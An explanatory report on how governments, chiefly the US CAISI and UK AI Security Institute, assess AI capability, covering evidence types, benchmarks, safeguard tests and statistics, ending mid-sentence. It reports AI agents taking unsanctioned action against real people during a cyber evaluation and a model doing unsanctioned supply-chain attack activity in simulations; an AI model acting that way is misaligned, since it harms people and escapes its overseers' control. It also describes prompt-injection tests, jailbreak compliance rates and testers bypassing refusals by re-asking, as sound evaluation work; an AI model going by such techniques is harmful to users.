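# Evidence standards for government assessments of AI capability

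## Who assesses AI capability for governments, and the kinds of evidence they use

A capability assessment is an official document that describes what an AI system can do and the evidence for it. Governments publish these assessments partly to check companies' claims about their products, and partly to prepare for what the products make possible, including cyberattacks. The evidence varies widely in strength. Some comes from tests that government staff ran, and some from company accounts or incident logs. Assessors also quote developers' announcements and, occasionally, someone's expectations about the future.

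One example is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in July 2026. It covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text and other data. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights and run it on their own machines.

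CAISI covers four subjects: overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, resistance to attackers who try to hijack the model, and safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Each subject opens with a summary table of three rows. Shortened, two of those tables look like this. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the Claude Opus models from Anthropic, both American companies.)

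| Row in CAISI's table | Overall capabilities | Cyber capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI Overall Assessment | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the US frontier; on a par with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | Probably the strongest open-weight model at its release; well short of the best closed US models |
| CAISI Results | Competitive with other leading open-weight models in software, science and mathematics | Below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks; close to Opus 4.6 of February 2026 |
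| Developer's Self-Reported Results | Z.ai calls it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and places it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; CAISI adds a comment | Z.ai reported no results |

The top row of each table states a conclusion, and the two rows below it give the evidence. CAISI qualifies the conclusion with "probably" in three of the four tables. In the bottom row of the table on coding, CAISI quotes Z.ai and agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on a software benchmark CAISI built, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than either of the models Z.ai had chosen for comparison. Z.ai had published no scores on the other three subjects, and CAISI noted this in the bottom row of those tables.

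### Four kinds of evidence

CAISI says its report draws on its own evaluations and the developer's self-reported results. Official assessments also use other kinds of evidence, and each kind needs a name.

A tested result is a measurement that the assessor made, and for which it states the model version, the settings and the scoring. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles is one. An institutional record is a document or dataset that an organisation keeps for its own or legal purposes, such as a filing, a contract, an incident report or a usage log. The accounts of Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, are an example. (CAISI puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million but attaches no source to the figure, so a reader cannot tell whether it came from the accounts.)

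A developer claim is a statement or score that the model's developer has published and the assessor has not reproduced, such as Z.ai's placing of GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Speculation is a statement about capability that no test or record directly supports, including any forecast not labeled as a forecast. An example is the warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is coming soon, reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

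A well-informed prediction is still speculation, not a tested result, even if it later comes true. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff expected the ability to build complete cyberattacks to spread from their own model, Claude Mythos Preview, to many others. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a later model from Z.ai had this ability.

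Each label applies to a single statement, and a statement's label can change. CAISI reran two of the benchmarks on which Z.ai had published scores for GLM-5.2 and reproduced the results, so those scores are now tested results. Some statements are harder to label. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Their finding about Claude is a developer claim. Their figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't quite fit any of the four definitions, because it is a real measurement made by a company with a commercial interest in the result. An official assessor should treat it as a claim until someone without that interest repeats the test.

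The division into four describes practice, not a rule. CAISI names only two types of source. Neither CAISI's published mandate nor the UN's account of its scientific panel on AI sets out a way to grade evidence.

Distinguishing the kinds of evidence guards against two errors. The first is treating a weak source as if it were a strong one. For example, the sentence that places GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 appears in a report from a US government measurement agency, so a hurried reader could cite it as the agency's finding. Only the row label, the quotation marks and CAISI's comment show that it isn't, and people tend to leave out all three when they copy a sentence into a briefing.

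The other error is to fill a gap with an inference and not say so. CAISI does not guess whether Z.ai published no cyber scores because it ran no such tests or because it disliked the results. Elsewhere in the report, CAISI had run only part of a set of hacking puzzles on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, so it estimated the full score statistically at 32% and marked the number as imputed. For a second cyber benchmark, it had no score for that model and printed "N/A". An estimate like the 32% does no harm as long as it stays marked, because readers can tell it isn't a measurement.

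### The vocabulary of testing

In the simplest tests, a model answers questions and evaluators mark the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. The five models in CAISI's comparison all scored between 90% and 96% on it, so the test does little to distinguish them.

Harder tests usually require an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. The software around the model that makes this possible is called the scaffold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, is one such test. It gives the agent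 a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The agent has to use these to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark has 41 such flaws, and the score depends on how close the agent gets to full control of the target.

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, software and computing budget a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. Britain's AI Security Institute also includes extra training on the type of task being tested and bypassing the model's safeguards. Small choices in elicitation can affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The model scored 5–10% lower without it. A score therefore describes a model under a particular elicitation, and better elicitation may raise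 it. In its early years, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it was far from being able to claim it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could.

Safeguards interfere with measuring capability, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. CAISI therefore ran its capability tests on versions of the American models without their developers' usual filters. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results for these models as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

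Claims about what a model can do, what it tends to do and what it has done in use are separate, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

A single success is enough to show that a model can do a task. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They add that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could attack a well-defended company.

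Claims about what a model "tends to do" concern how often it does something, usually something nobody asked for. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with a product or service that the real target relies on. The finding describes how the model tends to behave in simulations, and does not show that it is better at such attacks or that it has carried one out against anyone.

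To say what a system "has done in use", an assessor needs evidence from outside the test. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This statement is about real-world use but rests on the developer's word, which shows that the kind of statement and the kind of evidence vary independently. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's trends report as an account of what systems can do in controlled tests, and explicitly not as an assessment of real-world risks today.

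Evaluations occasionally produce evidence of real-world harm as well as test results. The AI Security Institute has disclosed an incident in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The incident began in a test, and a single incident can't be used to estimate how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

### Bodies that test models

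Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. NIST sets out the mandate on its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess adversaries' systems and the state of international competition, represent US interests abroad, and help secure American dominance of international standards. This mandate gives CAISI a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, which is a good reason to want its settings and scores published. It doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, and CAISI rated the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as probably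 harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

The longer name dates from the autumn of 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and Giella reports that agencies must now write "SI" or "superintelligence". The order presumably prompted the centre's change of name, though NIST gives no reason on the centre's page. Developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but an "SI system" in a CAISSI document is what CAISI called an AI system in August, so the new term is not a finding about capability.

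The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading AI systems before their release, works with the companies to fix the problems it finds, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. Its own website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while GOV.UK, the government's main site, lists it under the Cabinet Office. In *Early lessons*, the institute said the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe, and it warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It thought outside testers could still check companies' claims about their products, because the testers have no product to sell.

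Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, also tests AI models. It published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026. The institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI had published its own assessment of the model on 17 September.

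Unlike these institutes, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises the developers of general-purpose models and can demand documents from them and evaluate their models itself. CAISI needs a company's agreement to access a closed model before release. It needs no permission to run an open-weight model. For example, it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

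The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes of this kind, including the British and American ones. It has published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI systems. The list covers methods, so it is useful for judging how far to trust a test, but it contains no findings about any model.

### Bodies that synthesise other people's evidence

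Two international bodies assess AI capability mainly by reviewing existing research. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, mandated the first, the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesizes current scientific evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

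The UN General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel synthesises and analyses existing research and covers only the non-military domain. It does not set rules, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The UN (2026) described the preliminary report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, though contributors to the International AI Safety Report might dispute that description.

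Unlike a single test, a synthesis can weigh many studies against each other and show where they conflict, but it does not make the underlying evidence stronger. If forty scientists repeat a score that Z.ai published and nobody reproduced, the score is still a developer claim. The two syntheses are also not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Both bodies draw on much the same research, so when they agree on what a model can do, they may be relying on a single test.

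## Tests that governments run themselves

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai released the model, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2 by then, so the assessment could inform people about it but not delay its release. An appendix explains how CAISI set up the tests. Most of the setup choices rule out a way the scores could be misleading.

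### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. If it had used Z.ai's online service or another company that hosts the model, it would have had to trust the host about which version was answering and whether anyone had added a filter. CAISI warns that tests through those services may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Running the model itself also keeps the questions away from Z.ai, which matters if CAISI wants to reuse them. CAISI can't do any of this with the closed American models, which it tested through cloud services, so its results for them depend more on the companies' cooperation.

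CAISI then had to choose which version of the model to run. The original stores each weight in 16 bits, and a smaller version stores each in eight. Shrinking a model this way, called quantisation, makes it cheaper to run, but it rounds the weights and can make the answers worse. CAISI ran the eight-bit version because that seemed to be the one Z.ai gives its own users. The scores therefore reflect the product most people get, and someone with more hardware might get slightly better results from the original.

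CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommended. These include how much text the model can take in at once, how randomly it chooses words and how long it reasons before it answers. A government tester that chose its own settings could be accused of handicapping a foreign model. Developers also publish settings so that others can match their scores. On its page for the later model *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai offers three levels of reasoning effort and tells anyone reproducing its benchmark results to keep the highest.

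In most of the tests that take many steps, every model worked with the same agent software, a standard agent from UK AISI's testing toolkit, Inspect. CAISI also capped how much each model could read and write. It counts in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and weights them by type:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Total input includes everything the agent rereads at each step, so it grows quickly, and CAISI gives it little weight. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads a million tokens of new material, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. Its count is 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 930,000, just under the one-million limit CAISI set for its hacking puzzles and for PortBench, its own software benchmark. The limit was 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source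 programs. For ExploitBench, CAISI adapted the agent to match the benchmark's public version and allowed 300 messages per task.

When every model gets the same agent and budget, none can score higher because it had better tools or more time, but a model might do better with software designed for it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI thinks its prompt, agent and budget are the likely reasons. Its 75.3% for GLM-5.2 can therefore be compared with its scores for other models, but not with a figure from a company's website.

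To check its installation, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026, and reproduced the results. A wrong setting or damage from quantisation would probably have lowered the scores. But both tests consist of short-answer questions, so they would not reveal a fault in how the model uses tools, and CAISI's hardest benchmarks depend on tools. A small loss could also go unnoticed, because CAISI's GPQA Diamond score has a standard error of two percentage points. CAISI doesn't state how close a score had to be to count as reproduced.

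The capability tests proper comprised nine benchmarks. Eight are public. PortBench, the private one, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases then check whether the new version works. These are six of the nine results, in per cent with standard errors:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
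| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs; private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

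GLM-5.2 is level with the American models in mathematics and only a little behind in science, but it is much further behind on hacking and on PortBench. The gap in software also depends on the test, as GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 38 on PortBench.

### Safeguards off for capability, on for security

CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, from system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. CAISI left system-level filters out of its capability tests on the American models, but the trained refusals stayed on for every model.

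In its tests of security and safeguards, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on, because it wanted to know how well those protections work. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without added filters, as someone hosting them privately would.

The capability table therefore compares models, not the products people can buy. The version of Opus 4.8 that scored 38.1% on ExploitBench is not available to ordinary customers, and the public version may block some of those tasks. Anyone with the hardware can run the version of GLM-5.2 that scored 21.4%. Readers can use the table to judge which country's developers have built the stronger model, but they also need the safeguard results to judge what a criminal could do with each one.

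CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. But the American models had filters and GLM-5.2 did not, so part of the difference may come from the filters rather than from how the American companies trained their models. The results don't separate the two. A company that builds a service on GLM-5.2 could also add its own filters.

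The results of the safeguard tests also depend heavily on the form of the request. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an attack on a piece of software but state no malicious aim, and the model refused none of them.

To test for hijacking, CAISI had each model work as an office assistant and hid malicious instructions in its emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, used a separate set of cases to pick the most effective ones for each model, and then measured how often those succeeded. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that keeps searching for new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models.

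### The assessments so far

CAISI published the first assessment in this series in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gives the main results:

- In software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best.
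- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, that same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.

The announcement also states that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That figure comes from model-sharing websites' records, not from a test.

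In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores support his claim more in some subjects than in others. In a table CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 got 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and the best American model got 90.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V3.1 got 40.0% and the best American model got 73.5%.

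CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, includes a table of scores on eight benchmarks. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The scores let readers see how the improvement varied by test. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but it scored 50.5% against 36.7% on CVE-Bench, another cyber test. CAISI also measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which was about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. It warned against comparing these figures directly with earlier ones because it had enlarged the set of questions since September.

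CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and published the results on 1 May. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but statistically estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, close to Opus 4.6's 91%. It did much worse on the two benchmarks whose tasks are not public, scoring 44% on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 scored 60%, and 46% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

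UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was narrower. They said the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selection of cyber tests, and they called the results preliminary. They published the assessment a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the planned release of the weights. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

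Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, with all of its points coming from the earlier stages of an attack. It didn't gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The agencies' simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and they estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11, and the leading American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, as described earlier, whereas the most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten.

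This assessment gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, but CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. The difference is nearly three times CAISI's reported standard error, and the agencies don't explain it. They may have changed a setting or run the test again. It is safer to compare Kimi K3's 32% with the 24% from the same document than with the older figure.

According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and its weights some time later. CAISI assessed the model's cyber capabilities in September. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had held that position in June, so such a claim needs a date. The Japanese evaluation of GLM-5.3 followed six weeks later, as a short note and a detailed report, according to 日本時事新聞.

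### Choosing benchmarks in advance and keeping them private

A tester that runs dozens of benchmarks could publish only the ones on which a model did badly. Pre-commitment, which means fixing the list of benchmarks before seeing any results, prevents this. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI states that it pre-committed to its overall set of benchmarks. This matters because CAISI's results were less flattering than DeepSeek's own, and the two used different tests.

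Readers have to take CAISI's word for this, since CAISI published the statement with the results. A dated list published beforehand would be better evidence. Earlier reports provide a partial check. SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA and two of the mathematics benchmarks appear in the tables for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so CAISI cannot have picked them to make GLM-5.2 look bad. The rest of the list has changed. ARC-AGI-2 was in the DeepSeek V4 Pro report but not in the GLM-5.2 report, which added ExploitBench. CAISI gives no reason for the change, and the GLM-5.2 report contains no statement about pre-commitment. Testers often have good reasons to replace benchmarks, such as every model scoring close to 100%, but they should state those reasons.

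Pre-commitment also doesn't stop a tester from presenting results selectively. The same DeepSeek report includes a chart of benchmarks from CAISI's list on which V4 Pro lags behind American models. The chart doesn't show that V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 by one to five points on four of the nine benchmarks in the full table (FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests).

Private benchmarks require more trust than public ones. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether the instructions are clear or the hidden test cases are fair. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of the benchmark, but the GLM-5.2 report describes it in two sentences.

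Some checks are possible without seeing the tasks. One is to compare the private benchmark with a public one on a similar skill. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, four models come in the same order on both software tests:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

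GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops as far on PortBench as DeepSeek's model does, which makes it less likely that the benchmark is faulty or was designed to make Chinese models look weak. In the GLM-5.2 report, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench, so the two benchmarks probably measure somewhat different skills.

Outsiders can also download GLM-5.2, copy CAISI's settings and rerun the public benchmarks. If the scores match, there is a reason to trust the agency's private results too, though a match doesn't show whether the private tasks are good. A stronger check is for another institute to test the same model using its own tasks.

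### UK AISI's cyber tests

UK AISI did this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each of which measures a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does without its source code. The institute grades them by the experience a person would need:

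- 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security.
- 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience.
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years.
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute used 70 of the 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It also ran all 96 with a much larger budget, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. The expert level has only eight tasks, so each is worth more than 12 percentage points, and small differences between models at that level mean little.

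GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on these tasks. CAISI had reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities using different tasks and budgets. The agencies' agreement is better evidence than either result alone because an error in one set of tasks would not carry over to the other, although the two agencies cooperate and so are not entirely independent.

The second kind of test uses simulated networks, including The Last Ones. Here GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going. Across both kinds of test, AISI estimated that the open-weight models were four to seven months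 behind the closed ones.

The institute acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't look for the prompts and software that would suit them best. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

The two agencies also compared costs, with very different results. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. UK AISI put the cost per task at $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 on tasks that both models solved every time. Both results can be correct because the agencies compared V4 Pro with different models. CAISI excluded any American model that cost significantly more per token than V4 Pro, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. UK AISI chose Opus 4.5 because it performed about as well as V4 Pro on the short cyber tasks.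 Anyone who quotes either result should name the model V4 Pro was compared with.

### NIST's sequestered testbed

In July 2026 another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) says AITE uses a sequestered testbed, an environment closed to outsiders, where volunteers can have their models tested on unseen data. NIST supplies the data, measures and scoring, so all participants face the same test. The closed environment reduces the risk that a model has already trained on the test material.

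The first three tasks in NIST's AI evaluation program test how well models that handle both pictures and text can analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). These tasks have little to do with hacking or national rivalry. NIST plans to add more tasks.

AITE protects its whole programme by using private data, whereas most of CAISI's capability benchmarks for GLM-5.2 were public. But AITE depends on developers volunteering, and those that expect a poor result can stay away, so a ranking of its participants would not cover all the models in use. CAISI can test any open-weight model, even if the developer would prefer it not to.

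Most of the capability tests described here have the model work alone, so they don't measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help. In late 2026, CAISSI (formerly CAISI) published a draft guide to measuring uplift. NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027.

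## From test scores to an estimate of capability

CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, give or take 2.9 percentage points. To judge how capable the model is, an assessor has to estimate how much chance could have affected that score and then combine it with results from other benchmarks. Some assessors also convert the combined result into a time gap, such as "eight months behind". Each step adds assumptions, and the published margins of error cover only some of them.

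### The margin on a single score

The 2.9 is a standard error, which estimates how much a score typically varies by chance. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, and each task counts as either solved or failed, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 puzzles, so GLM-5.2's standard error is √(0.393 × 0.607/285) = 0.029, or 2.9 points, which matches CAISI's figure. The formula also reproduces CAISI's figures for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the same puzzles. Because the number of puzzles is under the square root, CAISI would need four times as many to halve the standard error.

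A 95% confidence interval is wider, running from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For GLM-5.2, that is 33.6% to 45.0%. If CAISI repeated the test many times, each time with a fresh set of similar puzzles, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows standard errors in its results table and bar charts of benchmark scores, but 95% confidence intervals in its charts of progress over time. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI used 95% intervals in their bar chart of ExploitBench scores. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% interval will think a score is about twice as precise as it is.

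The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is √(a² + b²), where a and b are their standard errors. Opus 4.8 scored 48.4 ± 3.0 on the puzzles, 9.1 points more than GLM-5.2. The standard error of that difference is 4.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 17.3. Opus 4.8 is therefore probably better at these puzzles, even though the two models' 95% intervals overlap. Both models attempted the same puzzles, so comparing their results puzzle by puzzle would probably be more precise, but CAISI's report gives only the totals.

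### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

A benchmark score can vary because the model might answer the same question differently on another attempt, or because the benchmark might have included different questions. In February 2026, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), which covers how to separate these two sources of variation. According to the summary in NIST's *New Report*, the document distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

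Suppose a model always solves the same half of the 285 puzzles and never solves the rest. It will score 50% every time, so its benchmark accuracy is certain. But it might score 47% or 53% on 285 different puzzles, and the standard error of its generalized accuracy is 3.0 points.

The usual formula therefore suits generalized accuracy. NIST found that its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, and that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator needs the wider margin to estimate how well GLM-5.2 solves hacking puzzles in general, but can use a narrower one to check whether a new version of a model does better on the same 285 puzzles.

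Testers often let a model attempt each question several times. If the model makes K attempts at each of n questions, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W/(nK)

generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nK)

W measures how inconsistent the model is on the same question, and B measures how much its success rate varies from question to question. Extra attempts reduce only the part that contains W, so the tester needs more questions to reduce the rest.

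This affects how to read some of CAISI's smallest margins. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 ± 1.0 on SMT 2025, which has 58 mathematics problems. A single attempt at each would give a standard error of about 1.9. The published numbers are consistent with four attempts at each problem, since 227 right answers out of 232 is 97.8%, and the formula gives 1.0 if all 232 answers count as independent. But four answers to one problem are not independent evidence about mathematics in general. If CAISI calculated the margin this way, the standard error is at most 1.0 for accuracy on those 58 problems and between 1.0 and 1.9 for accuracy on similar problems. CAISI doesn't state which of these two accuracies its margins describe. NIST has itself complained that many AI evaluations fail to specify precisely what they measured.

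NIST AI 800-3 also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A GLMM estimates the odds of a right answer from the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. It treats the questions as random draws from a larger population, so it can use the results across all of them to estimate generalized accuracy. NIST tested the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the GLMM's estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the questions that the tester can only partly check.

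A GLMM can also provide information about the benchmark itself. GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic questions, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next. Adding questions would therefore improve the estimate more for the table problems, while repeated attempts would improve it more for the logic questions.

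### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A plain average of benchmark scores depends on how hard the tests are, and it is unfair to a model that took only the hardest ones. CAISI instead uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from one table of results. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ (theta) succeeds on a task with difficulty δ (delta) with probability

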